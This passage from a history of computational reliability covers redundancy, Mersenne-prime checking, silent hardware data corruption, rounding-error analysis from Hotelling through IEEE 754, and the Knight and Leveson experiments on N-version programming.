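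His more practical method, *multiplexing*, replaces every wire with a large bundle. A bundle counts as "yes" if at least 93% of its wires carry a signal, and as "no" if at most 7% do. Between operations, the machine shuffles the wires and sends them in threes to majority voters. If 20% of the wires are wrong and these voters work perfectly, about 10% will be wrong after one round, 3% after two and 0.3% after three. These figures hold only if the errors in each group of three are independent, so the machine shuffles the wires to separate those from the same voter, which share its errors.

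Von Neumann calculated how much redundancy a computer would need if it had 2,500 tubes, each acting once every five microseconds. If a basic part failed once in 200 operations, the computer would need bundles of 14,000 wires to average eight hours between errors. Making the bundles 25% larger would make it about 1,600 times more reliable. He considered redundancy on this scale impractical with the technology of the time. He also called it unrealistic to assume, as he had, that a part's chance of failing never changes with its age, its inputs or its surroundings.

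Simple voting among three units was easier to use, and engineers came to call it *triple modular redundancy*. In a 1962 analysis that allowed for voting circuits that could themselves fail, Lyons pointed out that each unit could be anything from a single logic gate to a complete computer.

### The search for Mersenne primes

Modern computers are far more reliable than UNIVAC, but a long enough calculation can still hit a hardware error. The Great Internet Mersenne Prime Search (GIMPS) has been a good test of this since 1996. Its volunteers use their own computers to look for primes of the form 2ᵖ − 1, and now test numbers with millions of digits.

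GIMPS originally used the Lucas–Lehmer test. To test whether 2ᵖ − 1 is prime, the program starts with 4, then repeats the same step p − 2 times. It squares the current value, subtracts 2 and keeps the remainder after dividing by 2ᵖ − 1. The number is prime if the final remainder is zero. For 31, which is 2⁵ − 1, the sequence is 4, 14, 8, 0, so 31 is prime. Each step depends on the one before, as Hamming described, and a hardware error near the start would almost certainly make a prime look composite.

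GIMPS also checks its multiplications. The program squares huge numbers quickly using approximate decimal arithmetic, then rounds the results to whole numbers. A result of 17.04 becomes 17, but an error above 0.5 would give the wrong whole number. The program checks that the largest gap it measures between a result and the nearest whole number stays below 0.4.

This didn't catch everything, so GIMPS ran each test twice. Prime-Wiki's *Double check* explains that the last digits of the two final remainders had to match. The second run used a different random offset, which shifted the bits so that the computer did different arithmetic to reach the same answer. According to GIMPS, the first test alone had a 1 or 2% chance of missing a new prime. That is a high error rate for a single yes-or-no answer, even though each operation was extremely reliable.

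In August 2017 Robert Gerbicz proposed a way to catch hardware errors during the first run. GIMPS adopted it in 2018, along with another test that consists entirely of repeated squaring. This test starts with 3 and squares it p times, again keeping only remainders. If 2ᵖ − 1 is prime, the result is 9. For 127, which is 2⁷ − 1, the sequence is 3, 9, 81, 84, 71, 88, 124, 9.

Gerbicz's check on this small example uses every second value, which gives 3, 81 and 71. The product of the first two leaves a remainder of 116 when divided by 127, and the product of all three leaves 108. Squaring twice turns 3 into 81 and 81 into 71, so it should turn the product 3 × 81 into 81 × 71. Multiplying by the missing 3 should then give the product of all three. Squaring 116 twice gives 36, and 3 × 36 is 108, as expected. If a fault had changed the 84 to 85, the third saved value would have been 113 and the product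 of all three would have been 27, so the mismatch with 108 would have exposed the error.

The check takes more work than it saves on an example this short. In a real test, the program might save a value every 1,000 squarings and check the saved values once every million. That would add about 2,000 multiplications per million squarings, or 0.2% more work. If the check fails, the program can return to the last point that passed. GIMPS puts the reliability of these results above 99.999%, but it still needed second runs to guard against program errors and forged results.

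A method by the cryptographer Krzysztof Pietrzak made most of those second runs unnecessary. Say a volunteer claims that squaring x a million times gives y, and also supplies the halfway value, m. The checker now has two claims to test, that 500,000 squarings take x to m and that another 500,000 take m to y. The checker combines them using a random number r, chosen after the volunteer has committed to m. If both claims are true, 500,000 squarings must take xʳ × m to mʳ × y. An accidental error in either claim will almost certainly make the combined claim false. The process is then repeated, and each round halves the remaining work, so after seven rounds the checker has fewer than 8,000 squarings left.

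The volunteer's proof is a certificate, which GIMPS says another computer can verify over 100 times faster than it could repeat the test. This nearly halves the project's total work. Hoffmann, Hubáček and colleagues (2023) dispute GIMPS's claim that the proofs are impossible to fake. They argue that the checks used by GIMPS and a similar project catch accidental errors, but that a malicious volunteer could still get a real prime rejected. When a number looks prime, GIMPS tests it again with the Lucas–Lehmer method.

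### Processors that silently miscalculate

Large computing companies have found faulty processors that give wrong answers without crashing or reporting an error, a problem engineers call *silent data corruption*. In *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (2021), Harish Dixit and colleagues at Facebook, now Meta, described a case in which files were disappearing because one processor core sometimes calculated their size as zero. The core returned 0 for the whole-number part of 1.1⁵³, which is 156, but calculated 1.1⁵² correctly. Tests on hundreds of thousands of Facebook's machines found hundreds of faulty processors like this.

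Peter Hochschild and colleagues reported in *Cores that don't count* (2021) that Google had found a few faulty cores per several thousand machines. One core made a consistent mistake when encrypting data and exactly reversed it when decrypting. Encrypting a file and decrypting it again on that core would have returned the original, but decrypting the encrypted file on other machines produced gibberish. Error-correcting memory cannot prevent this, because the core makes the mistake before the data reaches memory.

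AI training is especially exposed to silent data corruption because it keeps thousands of chips working together for weeks. In its 2023 technical report on its Gemini models, Google said it expected such corruption to affect training every week or two. Its engineers looked for bad hardware by replaying calculations exactly and testing idle machines. Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training Llama 3, a language model released in 2024, on up to 16,384 chips, and attributed six to silent data corruption. Six is a minimum, since it leaves out any corruption that nobody noticed.

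In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025), Jeffrey Ma and colleagues studied how such errors affect a model. They ran the same training on healthy machines and on machines that a cloud provider had removed from service for giving wrong results. Most of the individual errors were small, but the faulty machines could still produce models with different final weights (the numbers a model learns in training), and some runs had sudden jumps in the training error.

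## How numerical analysts learned to bound rounding error, 1943 to 1985

A computer whose circuits work perfectly still gets much of its arithmetic slightly wrong. It keeps a fixed number of digits, so it may store 1/3 as 0.3333333333, and it usually drops about half the digits of a product. Each *rounding error* is tiny, but a long calculation makes millions of them, and later steps can magnify the errors from earlier ones. Duplicate circuits like UNIVAC's cannot detect these errors, because both copies round the same way.

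Exact arithmetic would avoid rounding, but it is very slow. In *Numerical Stability in Gaussian Elimination* (2025), John Urschel solved 1,000 equations in 1,000 unknowns with rounding and then with exact fractions. With rounding, at 64 bits per number, the computer took a hundredth of a second and made an error of about four parts in ten trillion. With exact fractions it took almost 40 minutes, because the fractions kept getting longer. The value of the first unknown had more than 3,200 bits in both its numerator and its denominator. Scientists therefore accept rounding, but need some assurance that it hasn't ruined the answer. Numerical analysts, the mathematicians who study methods of calculation, learned to provide that assurance by studying how computers solve linear equations.

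### Hotelling's warning

The usual method is *Gaussian elimination*. To solve x + y = 3 and 2x + 5y = 12, the solver subtracts twice the first equation from the second, which leaves 3y = 6, so y is 2 and x is 1. With more equations, each stage removes one unknown from all the equations below, until the last equation has only one unknown. The solver then works back up the list to find the others.

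In 1943 the statistician Harold Hotelling published a bound on the errors in this method. Dopico (2012), in *Alan Turing and the origins of modern Gaussian elimination*, simplifies the reasoning. At each stage, the computer subtracts from a coefficient the product of two others divided by a third. If each of those three may be wrong by 1%, the amount subtracted may be wrong by about 3%. That could grow to 9% at the next stage and 27% at the one after. Hotelling's bound grew even faster, as 4ⁿ⁻¹ for n equations. For 100 equations that is about 4 × 10⁵⁹, so getting ten correct digits would require carrying about 70.

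The bound assumes that the errors reinforce each other as much as possible at every stage. Hotelling nevertheless took it as a reason not to rely on elimination for large systems. He recommended iterative methods, which start with a rough answer and repeatedly improve it. Other researchers looked for such methods, although these usually needed much more computation than elimination. John von Neumann was also pessimistic about elimination at first, according to Urschel.

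### Eighteen equations at Teddington

James Wilkinson's wartime work gave him reason to doubt the pessimists. At Britain's Armament Research Department during the Second World War, he had to solve 12 equations on a desk calculator. As he recalled in *Some Comments from a Numerical Analyst* (Wilkinson, 1970), the remaining coefficients had become so small by the last stage that he expected at most six correct figures in his answers. He still wrote down ten, because he made fewer blunders when he kept to a regular pattern of work.

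Wilkinson then substituted the answers into the last of the original equations, and the two sides agreed to all ten figures. He put this down to coincidence, but the other eleven equations agreed just as well, and he couldn't explain why. He told his superior that he had the exact solution to a problem whose right-hand side differed from the given one only in the tenth figure.

In 1946 Wilkinson joined the National Physical Laboratory at Teddington, near London, to work with the mathematician Alan Turing on the design of a computer. He found that the most distinguished mathematicians were the most worried about elimination, and he kept quiet about his 12 equations for fear of looking foolish. When a set of 18 equations arrived, Wilkinson, Turing, Leslie Fox and Charles Goodwin decided to stop theorising and solve them by hand, though Turing expected the attempt to fail.

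The calculation went much as before. When the four men substituted their answers into the equations, the two sides differed by only about one part in ten billion. They also improved the solution with one or two further rounds of calculation, which showed that the first answers had been right to almost six figures. Elimination had clearly not lost all its accuracy, though Hotelling's bound allowed for that. But the answers were far less accurate than the substitution suggested, and nobody yet had a good explanation.

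### Bounds that people could use

Von Neumann and Herman Goldstine, who were planning a computer at Princeton, had meanwhile changed their minds about elimination. In *Numerical Inverting of Matrices of High Order* (1947), they studied how to calculate a matrix's inverse, a table of numbers that can be used to solve a set of equations for any right-hand side. They chose this problem because rounding was its only source of error. Most scientific calculations, they pointed out, have three others: the theory simplifies reality, the measurements are imprecise, and the computer has to cut short infinite mathematical processes. Analysis of the arithmetic cannot deal with the first of these, which is a matter for validation.

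They concluded that the error would usually grow no faster than the fourth power of the number of equations. The table compares how many digits a calculation might lose under the two estimates.

| Equations | Hotelling | von Neumann and Goldstine |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 8 | 8 |
| 50 | 30 | 10 |
| 150 | 90 | 12 |

Von Neumann and Goldstine proved a strict bound for each matrix, but it depended on properties of the matrix that nobody would know in advance. To get the figures in the table, they assumed values typical of random matrices and added a safety margin, so the figures usually hold but are not guaranteed. They also admitted that they could not analyse elimination in its general form. Their proof worked only for *positive definite* matrices, a special class that often arises when scientists fit curves to data.

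Their bounds were still cautious, because they assumed rounding errors never cancelled. If a computer adds up 10,000 numbers, each wrong by up to half a unit in the last place, the total could be wrong by as much as 5,000 units. If the errors are random, the total is typically wrong by only about 29 units. Von Neumann and Goldstine thought they could have saved several digits by using probabilities throughout, but they preferred a guarantee.

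Their procedure would either produce an approximate inverse or establish that the matrix was too close to one that has no inverse. In the second case, the user would know that the data could not support an answer, instead of receiving a meaningless one.

Turing's *Rounding-off Errors in Matrix Processes* (1948) took on the general case and called Hotelling's estimate "far too pessimistic" for all normal cases. Turing found that the errors depended mainly on how sensitive the equations were to small changes in their coefficients. He named his measure of this sensitivity the *condition number*, and called very sensitive equations *ill-conditioned*. Such equations are common in practice. For example, when someone fits a complicated surface to measurements from one small region, many different surfaces fit almost equally well, so a tiny change in the measurements can change which one fits best.

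Wilkinson thought the 18 equations had made Turing reconsider. Turing credited Fox's practical work with elimination, which had shown no sign of the exponential growth that Hotelling feared. He also acknowledged that von Neumann had told him about similar results in January 1947. On either account, a few successful hand calculations persuaded Turing to look for a better theory. He still needed one, because systems of 12 or 18 equations were a small sample of the problems people would soon give computers.

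Historians disagree about who deserves the most credit. In *John von Neumann's Analysis of Gaussian Elimination* (2011), Joseph Grcar calls the Princeton paper the first in modern numerical analysis. He also traces measures of sensitivity to the 1930s, before Turing named them. Dopico credits Turing with the concept as well as the name, but agrees that neither paper gave a satisfactory account of elimination, which came from Wilkinson in 1961.

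### Backward error

Wilkinson measured the error in a computed answer by the smallest change to the original problem that would make the answer exactly right. This change is called the *backward error*. The more natural measure is how far the answer is from the true one. Wilkinson had told his wartime superior about this idea, and he now made it the basis of a theory.

In the usual notation, Ax = b stands for a set of equations, where A is the matrix of coefficients, x the list of unknowns and b the list of right-hand sides. Suppose the computer returns x̂ instead of x. Backward error analysis looks for a small matrix E such that

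(A + E)x̂ = b exactly.

Wilkinson proved that elimination, with a precaution described below, always gives an answer for which such an E exists. He also gave a limit on its size, which is tiny in nearly all practical cases. A small backward error is often the most anyone can reasonably ask for. The coefficients may come from measurements, and a computer usually has to round them to store them, so it is already solving a slightly different problem before it does any arithmetic.

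But a small backward error does not guarantee an accurate answer. Since Ax and (A + E)x̂ both equal b, subtracting Ax̂ from each gives A(x − x̂) = Ex̂, so x − x̂ = A⁻¹Ex̂, where A⁻¹ is the inverse of A. If A⁻¹ is large, a small E can cause a large error in x̂.

To make this precise, let the size of a list be its largest entry, ignoring minus signs, and let the size of a matrix be the largest total in any row, again ignoring minus signs. The condition number is the size of A multiplied by the size of A⁻¹. It follows from the last equation that

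relative error in the answer ≤ condition number × relative backward error.

The relative error here is the size of x − x̂ divided by the size of x̂, and the relative backward error is the size of E divided by the size of A. As a rule of thumb, the solution can lose four digits of accuracy when the condition number is 10,000.

Consider these two equations:

x + y = 2
x + 1.0001y = 2.0001

The true solution is x = 1, y = 1. Suppose someone proposes x = 2, y = 0 instead. Both left-hand sides then equal 2, so the first equation holds exactly and the second is off by only 0.0001. These differences, 0 and 0.0001, are called the *residual*. Anyone who checked the answer by substitution might well accept it, even though x is twice its true value and y is 0 instead of 1.

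On a graph, the equations are two almost parallel lines. They cross at (1, 1), but the point (2, 0) is very nearly on both because the lines are still so close together there. The wrong answer, x = 2, y = 0, would be exactly right if the second equation began with 1.00005x instead of x, because 2 × 1.00005 is 2.0001. The size of A is 2.0001, so the relative backward error is 0.00005 divided by 2.0001, or about 0.000025.

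Such a small change can matter so much because A has a large condition number. The inverse of A has the rows (10,001, −10,000) and (−10,000, 10,000), so its size is 20,001. Multiplying this by 2.0001, the size of A, gives a condition number of about 40,000. The bound on the relative error is the condition number times the relative change, 40,000 × 0.000025, or about 100%. The actual error is 1 in an answer of size 2, which is 50%.

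This limits the simplest check on a solution, which is to substitute it into the equations. If the two sides agree exactly and the equations have only one solution, the answer is right. With rounded numbers, the two sides rarely agree exactly, and a close match shows only that the answer solves a similar problem. Dopico gives a more extreme case with three equations and a condition number of about 10²². The residual, or difference between the two sides, was about as small as the computer's precision allowed, but the error in the answer was 100%.

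Whether (2, 0) is a bad answer depends on where the coefficients came from. If they are exact, the answer is wrong, and a computer that carries 16 digits would get about 11 digits right. If they are measurements that could be off by 0.0001, nobody can tell whether (1, 1) or (2, 0) is closer to the truth. More careful arithmetic wouldn't help, and the scientist needs better measurements or a different experiment.

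### Why people still use elimination

A method can cause large errors even when the equations are well behaved. The equations 0.0001x + y = 1 and x + y = 2, for example, have a solution in which x and y are both very close to 1. A computer that keeps three significant digits might subtract 10,000 times the first equation from the second. It should get −9,999y = −9,998, but it rounds both numbers to −10,000 and finds that y is 1. Putting this into the first equation gives x = 0. Multiplying by 10,000 made the first equation's numbers so large that rounding erased the second equation's contribution.

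Swapping the equations first solves the problem. Subtracting 0.0001 times x + y = 2 from the other equation does no harm, and the computer gets 1.00 for both unknowns. This precaution, which is part of Wilkinson's analysis, is called *partial pivoting*. At every stage, the computer finds the largest coefficient of the unknown it is about to remove and moves the equation containing it to the top.

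Even with pivoting, the numbers can grow during elimination. Wilkinson's limit on the backward error is proportional to the *growth factor*, the ratio of the largest number that appears during elimination to the largest in the original matrix. The growth factor is usually small, but it can double at every stage. Wilkinson found simple matrices for which it does, with 1 on the diagonal and in the last column, −1 below the diagonal and 0 everywhere else. With 100 equations the growth factor is 2⁹⁹, which would lose about 30 digits of accuracy. Hotelling's fear of exponential growth was therefore partly justified, but such matrices are rare.

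Urschel used the standard command in the programming language Julia to solve a system of 100 equations with one of these matrices. The condition number was only about 45, so the system could be solved accurately. But the error was larger than the answer, and nine of the last ten unknowns came out as zero, with no warning from the program. Popular commands in MATLAB and Python use the same method and have the same weakness.

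Substituting the answer back into the equations would have exposed this failure. By the bound above, an answer this wrong for equations with such a low condition number must have a backward error of at least about 1%, and so a large residual. A large residual shows that the method has failed, but a small one may still go with a wrong answer if the condition number is large, so it makes sense to check both. Neither check takes nearly as much work as solving the equations exactly.

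One safer method, QR factorization, avoids the growth altogether but takes about twice as many operations. Most practitioners prefer the faster method, which they trust because decades of use have turned up very few bad cases. A theorem shows exactly what could go wrong. Relying on the track record is reasonable for everyday work, but less so for an unusual problem where a mistake would do serious harm.

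Mathematicians have struggled to explain why the bad cases are so rare. In 2012 Nick Trefethen offered $1,000 for a proof that, for random matrices, the growth factor almost never gets much above the square root of the number of equations. Urschel tested 400,000 random matrices, with up to 2,048 equations, and the growth factor never reached twice the square root. In 2024 Han Huang and Konstantin Tikhomirov proved a weaker limit that still rules out exponential growth for nearly all random matrices. The prize was unclaimed when Urschel wrote in 2025. Even a full proof would leave some doubt about practical work, because the equations that scientists solve are not random.

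A more thorough precaution, *complete pivoting*, searches the whole remaining matrix for its largest number. Mathematicians suspected from the 1960s that with complete pivoting the growth factor could never exceed the number of equations. In 1991 Nick Gould used a computer to find a counterexample with 13 equations and a growth factor of 13.02. The excess was so small that rounding error might have caused it, but a year later Alan Edelman used exact arithmetic to confirm that the growth factor can exceed the number of equations.

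### Arithmetic with guaranteed bounds

Wilkinson's theorem can be used to predict how well a method should perform. Turing pointed out that people may also be willing to do some extra work afterwards to check a particular result. For a claimed inverse B, he suggested multiplying it by the original matrix and seeing how far the product is from the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number 1. For example, if 0.33 is claimed to be the inverse of 3, the product is 0.99, which is 0.01 less than 1. The claimed inverse can then be wrong by at most 0.33 × 0.01 / 0.99, or about 0.0033, which here equals the actual error. Unlike a small residual, this check limits the error in the answer itself. It takes about as much work as finding the inverse, and the checker still has to allow for rounding in the check.

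*Interval arithmetic* deals with that last difficulty. Turing considered it in 1946, and the American mathematician Ramon Moore developed it into a general method in the 1960s. The computer stores two numbers for each quantity, a lower limit and an upper limit, and rounds the lower one down and the upper one up. With three digits, 1/3 becomes the interval from 0.333 to 0.334. Doubling it gives 0.666 to 0.668, which must contain 2/3. If the program and the machine work correctly, the true result stays within the interval no matter how many operations follow.

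The method would have given a warning about the two nearly parallel lines. Suppose the right-hand side of the second equation is between 2 and 2.0002. Subtracting the first equation leaves 0.0001y between 0 and 0.0002, so y is between 0 and 2. Since x is 2 − y, it is also between 0 and 2. Intervals this wide show that neither (1, 1) nor (2, 0) is a reliable answer.

Intervals can also be much wider than they need to be. If x is between 0 and 1, then x − x is 0, but interval arithmetic treats the two copies of x as unrelated and returns −1 to 1. When a computer carries out elimination entirely with intervals, this effect can make them widen exponentially, much like Hotelling's bound, until the limits are still correct but too wide to be useful. Programmers usually do better by finding an approximate answer with ordinary arithmetic and then using intervals to prove that the true answer is close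 to it, as in Turing's check.

The best-known proof by interval arithmetic concerns the *Lorenz attractor*. In 1963 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz published three simple equations for a moving fluid:

x′ = 10(y − x)
y′ = 28x − y − xz
z′ = xy − (8/3)z

The symbols x′, y′ and z′ are the rates at which x, y and z change. When a computer plots the solutions, they trace a shape like a pair of butterfly wings and never settle down. But two paths that start very close together soon separate, so a single rounding error eventually puts the computed path far from the true one. Thousands of people had seen the butterfly on their screens, but the true solutions could still have behaved differently. In 1998 Stephen Smale included the question of whether they did in a list of problems for the next century.

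Warwick Tucker, then a doctoral student at Uppsala University, solved it soon afterwards. He placed an imaginary flat sheet across the attractor and covered part of it with small rectangles. His program followed each rectangle along the flow until it returned to the sheet, using intervals to enclose every path from it. The program confirmed that all the rectangles landed within the region they covered together, so paths could not escape. It also confirmed that the flow stretched the rectangles, forcing nearby paths apart, which makes the system chaotic.

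Tucker only had to follow paths for one trip back to the sheet. They always return to the same region, so the same argument covers each later trip. This avoided having to predict where a single path would be after a long time, which rounding makes impossible. Near one point, paths slow down so much that a trip can take arbitrarily long, so Tucker replaced the step-by-step calculation there with separate mathematical analysis.

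The result still depended on a long program being free of errors that would affect it. In 2018 Fabian Immler repeated the numerical part with a program he had proved correct in Isabelle, software that checks every step of a mathematical proof.

### Kahan and the 1985 standard

Any bound on rounding error assumes something about how the machine rounds. Wilkinson assumed that each operation's result differs from the exact result by at most a tiny fixed fraction of it, but some computers didn't meet this condition. For example, a three-digit machine subtracting 0.999 from 1.00 might drop the last 9 when it lines up the two numbers. It would then calculate 1.00 − 0.99 and get 0.01, ten times the correct answer. IBM's System/360 computers, introduced in the 1960s, had a similar flaw in their more precise arithmetic, and IBM later modified machines it had already delivered.

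Programs could therefore work on one manufacturer's computer and fail on another's. In his 1970 lecture, Wilkinson complained that numerical analysts had stopped trying to influence the design of computer arithmetic, and asked, "Need the arithmetic be so bad!" Old desk calculators had kept all 20 figures when adding up products of ten-figure numbers, but most electronic machines did worse. Wilkinson saw some hope in the work of William Kahan, a Canadian mathematician who had been pressing manufacturers to improve their arithmetic.

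In the late 1970s Kahan advised Intel on the arithmetic for a new chip, the 8087, and his ideas became the basis of an industry standard, which the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers adopted in 1985 as IEEE 754. Its main rule is that when a computer adds, subtracts, multiplies, divides or takes a square root, the result must be the same as if it had calculated the exact answer and then rounded it. For 64-bit numbers of ordinary size, this limits the relative error of each operation to about 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶. Wilkinson had assumed that computers kept to a limit of this kind, and manufacturers now promised it.

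The standard also defined results for operations that have no ordinary numerical answer. Dividing 1 by 0 gives infinity, and dividing 0 by 0 gives a special value called "not a number", which normally carries through later steps so that the user can see something went wrong. Programs can also round up or down, as interval arithmetic requires. Because the standard set one correct result for every division, nobody could defend the wrong quotients from Intel's Pentium chip in 1994 as a different style of rounding.

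IEEE 754 made single operations predictable, but two computers that follow it can still get different answers from the same program. The 1985 version had no rules for functions such as sines and logarithms, and it did not fix the order in which a program adds a list of numbers, which can affect the sum. With 64-bit arithmetic, adding 1 to 10¹⁶ gives 10¹⁶ again, because the next number the computer can store is 10¹⁶ + 2. Subtracting 10¹⁶ then leaves 0, but subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1.

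## Comparing independently written programs, 1977 to 2024

Even a computer with flawless circuits and predictable arithmetic gives wrong answers if the programmer made a mistake, and running the program again only repeats it. In 1977 Algirdas Avizienis and Liming Chen, of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), proposed having separate teams write programs from one specification, running them all on the same input, and accepting the majority answer. They called this *N-version programming*, where N is the number of programs. In *Software Fault Tolerance* (1990), Avizienis traced the idea to Lardner's 1834 advice about human computers.

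### Separate teams and a vote

Avizienis kept his teams apart more strictly than Maskelyne had, forbidding them to communicate with each other. They sent questions in writing to a coordinating team, which kept every message so that anyone who later found the same fault in two programs could check whether the teams had shared information. The specification was supposed to state what the programs must do without suggesting how, because a hint about the method could lead every team to the same design. Avizienis also suggested requiring different programming languages, algorithms and testing tools.

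Two programs cannot produce a majority, but a disagreement still reveals a problem. John Knight and Nancy Leveson gave two examples in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps on the wings, and the system disconnected itself if their outputs differed too much. The aircraft could fly and land safely without the system. Swedish State Railways used two programs around Gothenburg, and the signals turned red when the programs disagreed.

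If three programs each fail on one input in 1,000, and they fail independently, a majority vote among them fails on only about three inputs in a million. Some people concluded that the individual programs need not be very good. Avizienis suggested in 1984 that combining programs that had not gone through the usual verification and validation might cut costs and increase reliability. Someone else proposed buying programs by mail order from hobbyists.

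These hopes depended on what Avizienis called a "fundamental conjecture", that programmers who work separately will seldom make the same mistakes. Earlier experiments had revealed some shared faults, but nobody had designed an experiment to test for independence. In two of the earlier experiments, the researchers had assumed that an answer was right whenever both programs gave it, so they could not have noticed a shared error.

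### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Knight and Leveson asked 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, to each write a program for a simplified anti-missile system. The program had to read up to 100 radar echoes, check 15 conditions, such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given size, and decide whether to launch an interceptor. Another team had already used the problem in an experiment, which helped Knight and Leveson remove ambiguities from the specification. They told the students not to discuss the work with one another, and they answered questions by email.

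Each program first had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson used a different set for each one, because a common set would have removed the same faults from every program. They then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had already undergone several million tests. A program failed a test if it crashed or if any of its 241 outputs differed. Because each input represented an unusual radar event, they estimated that a million inputs corresponded to about 20 years of use.

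The individual programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have produced about 127 such inputs.

| Programs failing on the same input | Inputs observed | Inputs expected if independent |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 551 | about 126 |
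| 3 | 343 | about 0.5 |
| 4 | 242 | under 0.01 |
| 5 | 73 | under 0.01 |
| 6 | 32 | under 0.01 |
| 7 | 12 | under 0.01 |
| 8 | 2 | under 0.01 |

Knight and Leveson tested whether chance could explain the excess by dividing it by the standard deviation expected under independence, about 11 (roughly the square root of 127). A result above 2.33 would have let them reject independence with 99% confidence, and they got 100.51.

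Four of the programmers made the same mistake of comparing the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. In exact arithmetic this makes no difference, but cosines barely change near zero. Angles of 0.001 and 0.002 radians have cosines of 0.9999995 and 0.999998, which a program that compares only five digits treats as equal. Other programmers made a mistake when testing whether three points lay on a straight line. If they do, the angle at any one of the points is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer remembered only one of these cases. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification for either mistake. They could not blame teaching at one university either, since each of the common faults they analysed involved programs from both universities.

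Voting still helped. A single program failed on average on about 700 inputs in a million. Based on the published counts, a majority vote among three programs would have failed on about 37 in a million, averaged over every possible trio. The trio would therefore have been about 19 times as reliable as one program, but if the programs had failed independently, it would have been more than 600 times as reliable.

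### The dispute with Avizienis

Avizienis denied that Knight and Leveson had tested his method. He complained that they had not documented isolation rules or a communication protocol, and that their numbers measured only "their casual programming process and their classroom programmers". He and his former students also argued that the problem was too small to allow much diversity and that 200 acceptance tests were too few. In a UCLA project, six teams had written automatic landing software for an airliner in six languages. Of the 82 faults removed before acceptance, only one pair was identical.

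In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990), Knight and Leveson answered that their programs had failed far less often than those in the UCLA experiments that had published failure rates. They had isolated their programmers in the same way as UCLA, and some were 3,000 miles apart. Their specification was short because they had left out guidance on how to solve the problem. The specification for the landing software was 64 pages long and prescribed many of the algorithms, which left its teams less room to differ.

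Knight and Leveson also objected to counting identical faults, because a voter compares the programs' outputs, and different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. In their own experiment, they had been puzzled to find joint failures caused by mistakes in seemingly unrelated parts of the programs. The UCLA team had not published the joint failure rates that would have settled whether its programs failed independently.

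A larger NASA project, described in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, came closer to settling the dispute. Four universities produced 20 programs by a method similar to UCLA's, and one of the critics, John Kelly, took part. According to Knight and Leveson, 921,000 tests again showed that the programs did not fail independently. An average program failed on 0.6% of inputs and an average group of three on 0.02%, so voting made failures about 30 times rarer.

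Some evidence supported the critics' argument about testing. *Experiments in fault tolerant software reliability* describes 20 programs with 61 distinct faults, of which fewer than 12% were correlated. As many as 14 programs shared a fault, but most of the shared faults were trivial and proper testing would have caught them. Only two of the shared faults were difficult, and both came from ambiguities in the specification. But Leveson and Timothy Shimeall had found that extensive testing was unlikely to reveal the faults behind joint failures. People who write tests may overlook the same cases as people who write programs.

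Knight and Leveson concluded only that the programs did not fail independently on the problem they had studied. They did not claim that N-version programming was useless. Their critics gave good reasons to repeat the experiment under other conditions, but offered no measurements showing that their own programs failed independently.

### Why separate programs fail on the same inputs

Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had already explained how this could happen in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (1985). They imagined all the programs that programmers might write for a given specification, and defined θ(x) as the proportion of those programs that fail on input x. θ(x) is high for hard inputs and near zero for easy ones.

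Now pick two programs at random, without letting the first choice influence the second. On a particular input x, both fail with probability θ(x)². Writing E for the average over the inputs that occur in use, the probability that both fail is

E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ).

The equality is the definition of the variance, Var(θ), which measures how much θ differs from one input to another. Assuming independence gives E[θ]². Since a variance is never negative, the true probability is at least E[θ]², and it is higher unless every input is equally hard.

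Suppose that half of all programs fail on the same 1% of inputs and that none fail on the rest. A random program then fails 0.5% of the time. If two programs failed independently, both would fail together 0.0025% of the time. But both can fail only on the hard inputs, where they do so a quarter of the time, so they actually fail together on 0.25% of all inputs. That is a hundred times the independent estimate, even though neither programmer copied from the other.

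Adding a third program and taking a majority vote would not help in this example. On a hard input, at least two of the three programs fail with probability 1/2, so the majority is wrong as often as a single program. If 60% of programs failed on the hard inputs, the majority of three would fail on them about 65% of the time, and adding more programs would raise that rate further.

Eckhardt and Lee also tried a milder case in which no input caused more than 10% of programs to fail and the average program failed on two inputs in 10,000. A designer who wanted fewer than one failure in a billion would need five versions if failures were independent, but 17 under their distribution. They had invented the distribution for illustration, since nobody had measured what share of a real population of programs fails on each input.

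Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the model in 1989 to teams that deliberately use different methods, in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*. Call the methods A and B, with difficulties θ_A(x) and θ_B(x). One program from each method will both fail with probability

E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A] E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The last term, the covariance, is positive if the two methods tend to have trouble with the same inputs, but it can also be negative. If programs written by method A fail only on a certain 1% of inputs, and those written by method B only on a different 1%, the two never fail together. Littlewood points out in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* that programs written by different methods could therefore, in theory, fail together even less often than programs that fail independently.

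Mixing the methods is also a safe choice for a designer with no reason to prefer either. The product of two numbers is never more than the average of their squares, so a pair with one program from each method will fail together no more often, on average, than two programs from one method picked at random. But nobody knows θ_A and θ_B in advance, so a designer cannot use the theory to predict how much a second programming language will help, or to find specific mistakes such as the students' omission of the case of three points on a line.

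### Diversity in aircraft

Airbus ran different programs side by side in its A320, A330 and A340 aircraft, but Boeing decided against doing so in the 777. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, report that Boeing did not want to restrict communication between its software and system engineers, because their conversations help catch mistakes in the requirements. Keeping programmers apart makes it harder for them to pass mistakes to each other, but also harder for them to find out that the specification is wrong. Each company used more than one type of processor, which guards against a fault in one chip design.

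By 2001 there were no reports of catastrophic failures caused by software design faults in safety-critical systems that ran independently written versions of a program. Littlewood and colleagues considered this weak evidence for the approach, because well-made single programs might have done just as well. Versions had sometimes disagreed in service, but brief hardware faults could also have caused that. Les Hatton, a geophysicist who studied software reliability, argued in 1997 that several versions were still a better investment than one very good version, because no known technique improved a single program as much as voting had improved reliability in Knight and Leveson's experiment. He assumed that voting would help better programs at least as much, which later critics questioned.

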